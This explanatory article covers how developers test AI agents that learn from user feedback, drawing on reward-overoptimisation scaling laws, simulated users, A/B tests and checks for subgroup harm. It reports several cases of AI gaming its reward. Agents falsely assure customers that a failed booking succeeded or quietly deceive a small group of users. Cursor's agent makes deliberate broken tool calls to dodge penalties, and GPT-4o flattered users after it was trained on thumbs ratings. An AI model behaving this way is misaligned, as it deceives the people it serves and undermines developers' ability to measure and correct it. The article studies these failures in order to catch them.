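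These experiments show that feedback gaming can emerge, but they don't measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. Their setting for advice on risky decisions is also unrealistic, because harmful choices always turned out pleasantly for the user. However, the pattern also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. No one seems to have directly replicated the experiments so far, with simulated or real users.

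Later work supports the premise that real people sometimes reward replies that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with an AI model and found that those flagged as having a moderate or severe potential to weaken users' control over their own beliefs and decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training on these ratings would therefore tend to favor such conversations, though the study doesn't show that it would make a model worse. A better-known warning came in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update. Users can also give misleading feedback on purpose, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies how one person's ratings could plant false information in a model that serves everyone.

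### Why the true score can rise and then fall

These are all cases of over-optimising a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the developer wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the effect grows. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, a program that scores answers. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model for a small model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the truth.

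The true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The amount of optimisation is measured by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The simplest method, called best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true gain follows the curve

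true gain = d · (α − β · d)

Here α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how quickly the damage builds up. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3 a quarter of the gain has gone, and at d = 4 all of it has. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was

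true gain = d · (α − β · ln d)

which also rises and falls, with its peak where ln d = α/β − 1.

Random noise in the proxy would not normally produce this shape. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, equal to h² in the earlier model of selection by luck. The proxy then overstates the expected gain but never turns it into a loss. A fall in the true score usually requires systematic errors in the proxy that further optimisation can exploit, such as a customer's willingness to believe assurances.

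Later studies have extended the curve. Some training methods learn directly from preferences without building a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the truth. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of feedback. In their model, the largest possible true gain grows roughly as

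√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once ln M is the smaller of the two, further optimisation brings no more real gain and risks over-optimising. Collecting more feedback raises the limit only slowly. Doubling it means multiplying ln M by four, which would take a developer from a thousand comparisons to about a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well.

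In that work, the comparisons reflected the true score with at most random errors, so more data reduced the proxy's mistakes. Customers who can't see that a booking failed make the same mistake every time, so more feedback from them would only reinforce it.

### The case for learning from users

Developers have good reasons to use this feedback anyway. It is plentiful and costs little, and it comes from the people the product is for, whose wishes may differ from those of paid raters. For some preferences, the user's verdict is the only test, as when Kate says she would rather have coffee. Agents can also learn from very little feedback when users see the result. In Kongsilp's shop with plain users, eight agents took in at least one lesson and learned only from clear verdicts, which were either read without error or interpreted by the first reader. Seven of them reached scores between 34 and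 61 after one to seven lessons.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried the approach on Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a reply, and do so about once in a thousand messages. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, and across ten versions of the chatbot its scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. This is good evidence that a model can predict hearts, but not that hearts measure the quality of an answer. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

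The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on three scores at once, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They compared two weights for the hearts with a version that ignored them, in a live test with at least a million prompts per version:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
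| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends well, and replies with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version that gave hearts a high weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version, which kept some of the extra hearts and lost much less helpfulness. Hearts alone favoured the high weight, so they could make that choice only because they had a second score, based on expert raters' preferences.

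Users' actions can be a better signal than their words. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' behaviour as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Cursor published no margins of error. It argues that people who need working code are hard to fool. A user who keeps an edit has at least had a chance to run it, but code with a hidden fault can stay in place for months.

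Cursor's training also had loopholes unrelated to polite users. The system discarded attempts in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so on tasks it was likely to fail, the agent learned to make a broken call to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues found the second problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code. They fixed both problems by changing the reward.

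### What a test has to add

The developer should record both the user's reaction and the independent outcome for every held-out task. The developer can then count how often users thanked the agent for a failure, before and after learning, as in the first table. A test on real bookings has to wait for refunds, complaints and cancelled trips, because a customer may discover the missing bag only at the airport. The developer should also keep at least one outcome measure out of the learning loop. If the agent learns from the database check, it may exploit gaps in that check, and only a different measure, such as an expert's review of a sample, would reveal this.

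Results should be reported separately for different groups of users. Suppose the travel agent improves from 50% to 58% for 98% of its customers, but learns to deceive the other 2% and never books their trips correctly. The overall score still rises by nearly 7 points. Developers can check for this by giving the agent the same request twice, changing only what it knows about the customer, and comparing what it does and says. The favourite-colour experiment shows that they can't list in advance every trait an agent might use. They can instead group customers by past feedback and look first at those who often thanked the agent for failed tasks. Small groups need many tasks for a reliable result, however. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting conversations like those the agent trained on, since other prompts may never trigger the behaviour.

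The most informative tasks are those where pleasing the customer and succeeding require different actions:

| Situation | What would please the customer | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| The booking system returns an error | "You're all set" | The customer learns that there is no booking |
| The fare rules forbid a refund | A promise that the money is on its way | A refusal with the correct reason |
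| The customer wrongly believes she needs no visa | Agreement | A correction before the agent books |
| The cheapest fare excludes the bag she asked for | The low price | The full price, including the bag |

An agent that refuses every request would pass the tasks in which the pleasing answer is wrong, so each of these needs a partner task in which the pleasing answer is right, such as a refund request for a fare that allows refunds. If the agent does well on the partner tasks but fails the original tasks more often after learning from feedback, it has learned to give the pleasing answer even when it is wrong.

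Steering is harder to score, because a customer who decides not to travel may have received good advice. The method in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) could be adapted to such cases. In the paper's experiments, people in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance or health with an AI model. The experiments separately measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. For the travel agent, the first measure would be how often it raises weak objections right after a failed booking, compared with when the booking system works. The second would be how many customers then give up their trip.

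## Simulated users and live experiments

To test how the agent handles a customer who wrongly believes she needs no visa, the developer can simulate that customer with a language model, as Kongsilp and Williams and colleagues did, or wait for real customers to bring such requests to the live service. With a simulated customer, the developer can repeat one request hundreds of times without anyone missing a flight because of a bad booking, but the simulation may behave unlike any real traveller. Testing with real customers avoids that problem but exposes them to the agent's mistakes.

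### Building a simulated user

A simulated user normally works from a written brief that the agent never sees. For the travel agent, it might contain:

| Part of the brief | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Fly to Lisbon on Thursday and return on Sunday, with a checked bag |
| Facts | Her name, nationality and customer number |
| Persona | Impatient, writes short messages |
| Hidden preference | Won't fly before 9:00, but mentions this only if the agent asks or offers an early flight |
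| Rules for reacting | Correct one mistake politely, repeat the request once, then give up |
| Ending | Stop when the trip seems to be booked, or after 15 messages |

The simulated customer should have only the information a real one would have. If she could read the booking database, she would complain about every bag missing from her booking, and the developer would never find out whether the agent can get her to thank it for a failed booking.

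In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) took their simulated users' goals from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, using a language model to summarise what each person had wanted. Their simplest simulator was a general-purpose model prompted to play a user who has that goal and doesn't give too much detail. A second version opened with the real person's first message, and a third added a persona, such as an impatient user, from a prepared pool. The fourth was a model trained to predict what WildChat users wrote next. They limited conversations to five user messages, which covers 91% of those in WildChat.

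*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also trained a simulator on human conversations, but had it write a private thought before each message. The training data for these thoughts came from people who had explained why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator also practised 13 awkward habits of real users, such as judging the result by criteria they never stated, changing the requirements halfway, and not answering the agent's questions.

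### How closely simulators resemble people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer. They used all 165 tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark in Kongsilp's last experiment. The same agent was used throughout, and it succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

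The transcripts help to explain why. Here is how people compared with GPT-4o in the customer's role:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, so the agent rarely had to ask. Four models that other teams had trained to simulate people instead lowered the agent's success rate below its rate with human users. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to poor instruction-following, not realism. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator can therefore produce a success rate close to the human one without behaving like a person, so the developer has to read transcripts as well as compare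 scores.

Phan and colleagues report a wider gap on τ-bench. Their GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three frontier models played the user, which they compare with 63.6% when people did. Zhou and colleagues measured exactly the same human figure with a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from that earlier study, some of the gap is due to the stronger agent.

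An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had never solved in five attempts with a simulated user to tasks it had always solved. By construction, its success with the simulator averaged 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks close. To measure the disagreement at each level, they used

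calibration error = average over difficulty levels of |success with people − success with the simulator|

with each level weighted by its number of human conversations. The result was 15.1 points. On the tasks the agent had never solved with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on those it had solved three times in five, with 39.0%. Part of the first gap would appear in any retest, because some of those tasks had merely been unlucky five times. Luck is a poorer explanation for the second.

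The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively, a difference that a single simulated score would have hidden. Success on the full set of 115 shopping tasks also varied with the model that simulated the customer, from 67.0% to 75.9% across four models.

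Telling a model to behave more like a person can make it a less realistic simulated user. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks with a persona based on their own findings. Some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but its score on a combined index of similarity, from 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. An impatient customer isn't impatient in every message, but *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found that models playing a persona keep to it more closely than real people do, which may partly explain the drop.

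Simulated users are also unreliable as graders. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. People also disagreed with the benchmark's database check, judging 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. But some participants may have missed real errors, as Kongsilp's customers did, and τ-bench is known to contain faulty tasks, so the disagreement doesn't show whether the participants or the check were right.

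### When the agent learns the simulator's habits

An unrealistic simulator can still measure learning accurately, provided the update doesn't teach the agent to exploit it. For example, if easy-going simulated customers add 14 points to the scores of both the old and the new version, the measured gain stays the same.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent that overfitted to its simulated customer. The 32-billion-parameter agent practised customer-service tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. In one run the customer's replies were highly predictable, and in another they varied more because the team had raised the model's temperature, which controls randomness. Practice scores rose faster and higher with the predictable customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the score of the agent trained on predictable replies peaked on shopping tasks after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell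 sharply, while its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high. The agent trained on varied replies kept its score with both customers and eventually overtook the other agent with GPT-4.1. Testing on new tasks with only DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer would not have revealed the decline.

Suh and colleagues followed the same question all the way to real people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulators, tested each copy with a simulator that none had met, and then had 283 people use the assistants for writing tasks. In each conversation a participant saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one. The gains below are in points on a 100-point scale, and the brackets hold 95% intervals:

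| Practised with | Gain with that simulator | Gain with the unseen simulator | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to play a user | 20.0 | 11.9 | 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9) |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 21.6 | 21.7 | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) |

The transfer ratio, applied to simulators, is 0.6 for the first assistant and 1.0 for the second. The unseen simulator thus ranked the two assistants correctly, but it also showed a gain of nearly 12 points for an assistant that people liked no better than the untrained one. This is possibly because the judge models that had rewarded the assistants in training apparently scored this test too, so the gain may partly reflect learning to get high scores from those models. The unseen simulator had also learned from WildChat users, though from different conversations, and this may have favoured the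 second assistant.

Phan and colleagues tested more widely, but only with simulated users. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with their own simulator, then tested both with nine other simulated users. The second agent scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1, so the result is unlikely to depend on one simulator's quirks. It is not known whether people would notice the difference.

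A lower score with a harder simulator is not in itself a sign that the agent learned bad habits. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, made customers harder to serve by deleting parts of their replies before the agent saw them. Each sentence had a 40% chance of disappearing. The customer's goal and knowledge stayed the same, so nothing else could explain a change in success. An agent with 4 billion parameters that had practised with complete replies lost 12.7 points on τ²-bench's shopping tasks and 10.9 on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. But the untrained agent had suffered from the missing sentences too:

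| Tasks and replies | Before practice | After practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, complete replies | 46.7% | 53.9% | 7.2 points |
| τ²-bench, sentences missing | 32.0% | 41.2% | 9.2 points |
| ToolWOZ, complete replies | 77.3% | 85.5% | 8.2 points |
| ToolWOZ, sentences missing | 69.0% | 74.6% | 5.6 points |

Most or all of the improvement carried over to customers who left out information. Training with such customers from the start brought no reliable benefit under ordinary reinforcement learning. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete brought no reliable benefit either. The agent asked questions five times as often after information was deleted from a reply, but its success hardly changed.

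Bao and colleagues also ran a small exploratory comparison of agents that had practised with either a larger or a smaller model as the customer. After four passes through the practice tasks, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, each did better with the other simulator. Every exam of a learning agent, not only the last, should therefore include a comparison between simulators.

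### Keeping some simulators out of practice

These results suggest treating simulators as the developer already treats tasks, with some for practice and others for the exam:

1. Divide the personas and hidden preferences before practice begins. New personas test whether the agent's lessons suit other kinds of customers. They don't test whether it has learned the phrasing of the model that plays them all.
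2. Choose at least two models from other companies to play the customer in the exam. Replace them if their scores have helped to decide which update to keep.
3. Give the old and new versions the same held-out tasks, once with the practice simulator and once with each of the new ones.
4. Score the booking database, and record the customer's thanks separately.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which version was running mark the conversations in which the simulator broke its brief, for instance by volunteering a hidden preference. Report how often this happened with each version, because an update may have taught the agent to provoke it.
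6. Have people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks, and check that the same version wins.

Suppose the travel agent gains 18 points with the simulator it practiced on and 7 with new simulators. The tasks are the same, so the other 11 points depend on which simulator plays the customer.

The last step follows Zhou and colleagues, who recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a limited check. They also advise anyone who improves a simulator with human conversations to hold out other conversations for testing it, since a simulator can also overfit.

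### A/B tests and customers kept on the old version

In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns real users to the old version or the new one and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the update. For an agent that learns, the developer has to assign each user, not each conversation, to a version. Otherwise the same person could get both versions, and her experience with one would affect her reactions to the other. If the agent keeps one memory for all its users, each version also needs its own copy, or the old version will pick up what the new one learns.

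The number of customers each group needs, for a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

customers per group = 7.84 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (q − p)²

where p and q are the rates in the two groups. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with one number for the 5% and one for the 80%. To confirm that the travel agent's correct bookings rose from 50% to 58%, the developer would need about 600 customers per group.

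An A/B test usually covers one update and lasts a week or two. To measure the effect of months of learning, the developer can keep a random group, perhaps 5% of customers, on the version that never learned. The difference in results between that group and everyone else is the combined effect of all the updates. Adding up the gains from the separate A/B tests would overstate this effect, because the developer launches changes that tested well, and some of them did so partly by luck. The group also controls for outside changes such as redesigned websites and busy seasons, which affect both versions, just as the copy without learning does in a series of exams.

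If the new version is better, people kept on the old one get worse service, and the developer can't delay fixing a dangerous fault for the sake of an experiment. The developer should make such fixes for both groups and record the date. The old version may also stop working when, for example, an airline changes its booking system. The new version would then look better because it had been maintained, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of learning.

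### When approval is both the lesson and the exam

Random assignment shows that the update caused a change, but the developer still has to choose which outcome to measure. Suppose a live test of the travel agent, with 200 customers per group, reproduces the earlier results. Thanks rise from 62% to 88%, a difference of more than six standard errors. Correct bookings rise from 50% to 58%, a difference of only 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. The test therefore gives strong evidence of a rise in thanks, which training had pushed up, but not in correct bookings, the outcome that matters. Adding customers would make the rise in thanks more certain, but it would not make thanks a better measure of whether the agent books correctly.

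OpenAI met this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The review before release included standard test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality, and safety tests that mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked with the model to judge how it felt to use. An A/B test with a small number of users then measured side-by-side preferences, patterns of use, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a kind of rating also used as a reward in training.

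The model's results on the test sets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and the release process had no test for it, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few people were uneasy about it, and it chose to launch.

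The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had realised that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

All of this is OpenAI's report of its own tests and decisions, and its explanation of the cause is much less certain. The company's "early assessment" was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy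 in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, is more definite and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives figures from the A/B test or reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. The case is therefore strong evidence that a bad update can get good ratings in a live test, but weaker evidence that training on ratings caused the sycophancy.

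OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some versions to volunteers first, and publish known limitations with each update. Its first statement had also said that long-term satisfaction would count for more. That should help with flattery that users grow tired of, but it would help less with mistakes they never discover.

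For the travel agent, the equivalent is to decide before the test which results could stop a launch. For instance, correct bookings must not fall by more than a set margin, and experts must find no more false assurances than before in a random sample of conversations. The sample has to include satisfied customers because those who believed a false assurance will be among them.

### Training on live use every few hours

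An A/B test requires the new version to stay the same long enough for the developer to measure it. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, may change too quickly for that. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described an update cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs the result through its own test suites. If there are no significant regressions, it releases the new version. At full speed, that would be more than 30 versions a week.

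Speed matters because the training works best on data from the version of the agent it is about to change. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to carry a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also prefer real users to simulated ones because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

Cursor stopped the broken tool calls described earlier by keeping those attempts and counting them as failures. The needless questions were harder to recognise because a question is often the right response to a vague request. No single conversation would have revealed the habit, but the share of edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

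Jackson and colleagues argue that each attempt by an agent to cheat real users is in effect a bug report. They say this holds only if the reward captures what users want. Their live comparison is a weak test of that condition, because it measures how often users keep edits and send dissatisfied messages, and both seem close to the reactions the agent learned from. A count of bugs found weeks later would be a more independent measure.

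A developer who tests 30 versions a week can't run a proper A/B test on each one, but can keep a group of customers on a version that hasn't learned from feedback and compare it with the current version every week. The test suite can't replace this comparison because the developer already uses it to select versions.

### Finding harm in a small group

Even a live test with a good measure of harm can miss damage to a few people. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the agent learned to treat 2% of users differently from the rest. Suppose that the travel agent, after a failed booking, talks 1% of all its customers out of their trip. After learning, it does this to 51% of a group that makes up 2% of customers, and still to 1% of the others. The overall rate becomes

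0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 51% = 2%

so a disaster for one group looks like a rise of a single point. By the formula above, detecting it takes about 2,300 customers per group. A large company has that many, but someone has to examine 4,600 conversations, and an automatic judge makes the job harder. If the judge catches every real case but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, the flagged share rises only from 5.95% to 6.9%. The test then needs about 10,400 customers per group.

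Sampling the vulnerable customers separately requires a far smaller test. For a change from 1% to 51%, the formula gives eight per group, though it is unreliable for such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, needs 13. The developer could find 13 such customers among about 650 random ones, or pick them out beforehand, for example from customers who have often thanked the agent for failed bookings. The developer has to select them using records from before the test, because the update may change who says thank you.

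The developer usually doesn't know which group to check, so it has to test many. With 50 groups and the usual 5% threshold, two or three would raise a false alarm even if the update had harmed nobody. Dividing the 5% by 50 lowers the threshold to 0.1%, but an effect this large would still show up with about 25 customers from each group on each version. Smaller effects need many more customers. The developer can screen the groups first with simulated customers, which puts nobody's trip at risk, and then examine real conversations from the groups with the worst results. A group that looks safe in simulation still needs some real conversations, since its simulated members may lack whatever trait the agent responds to.
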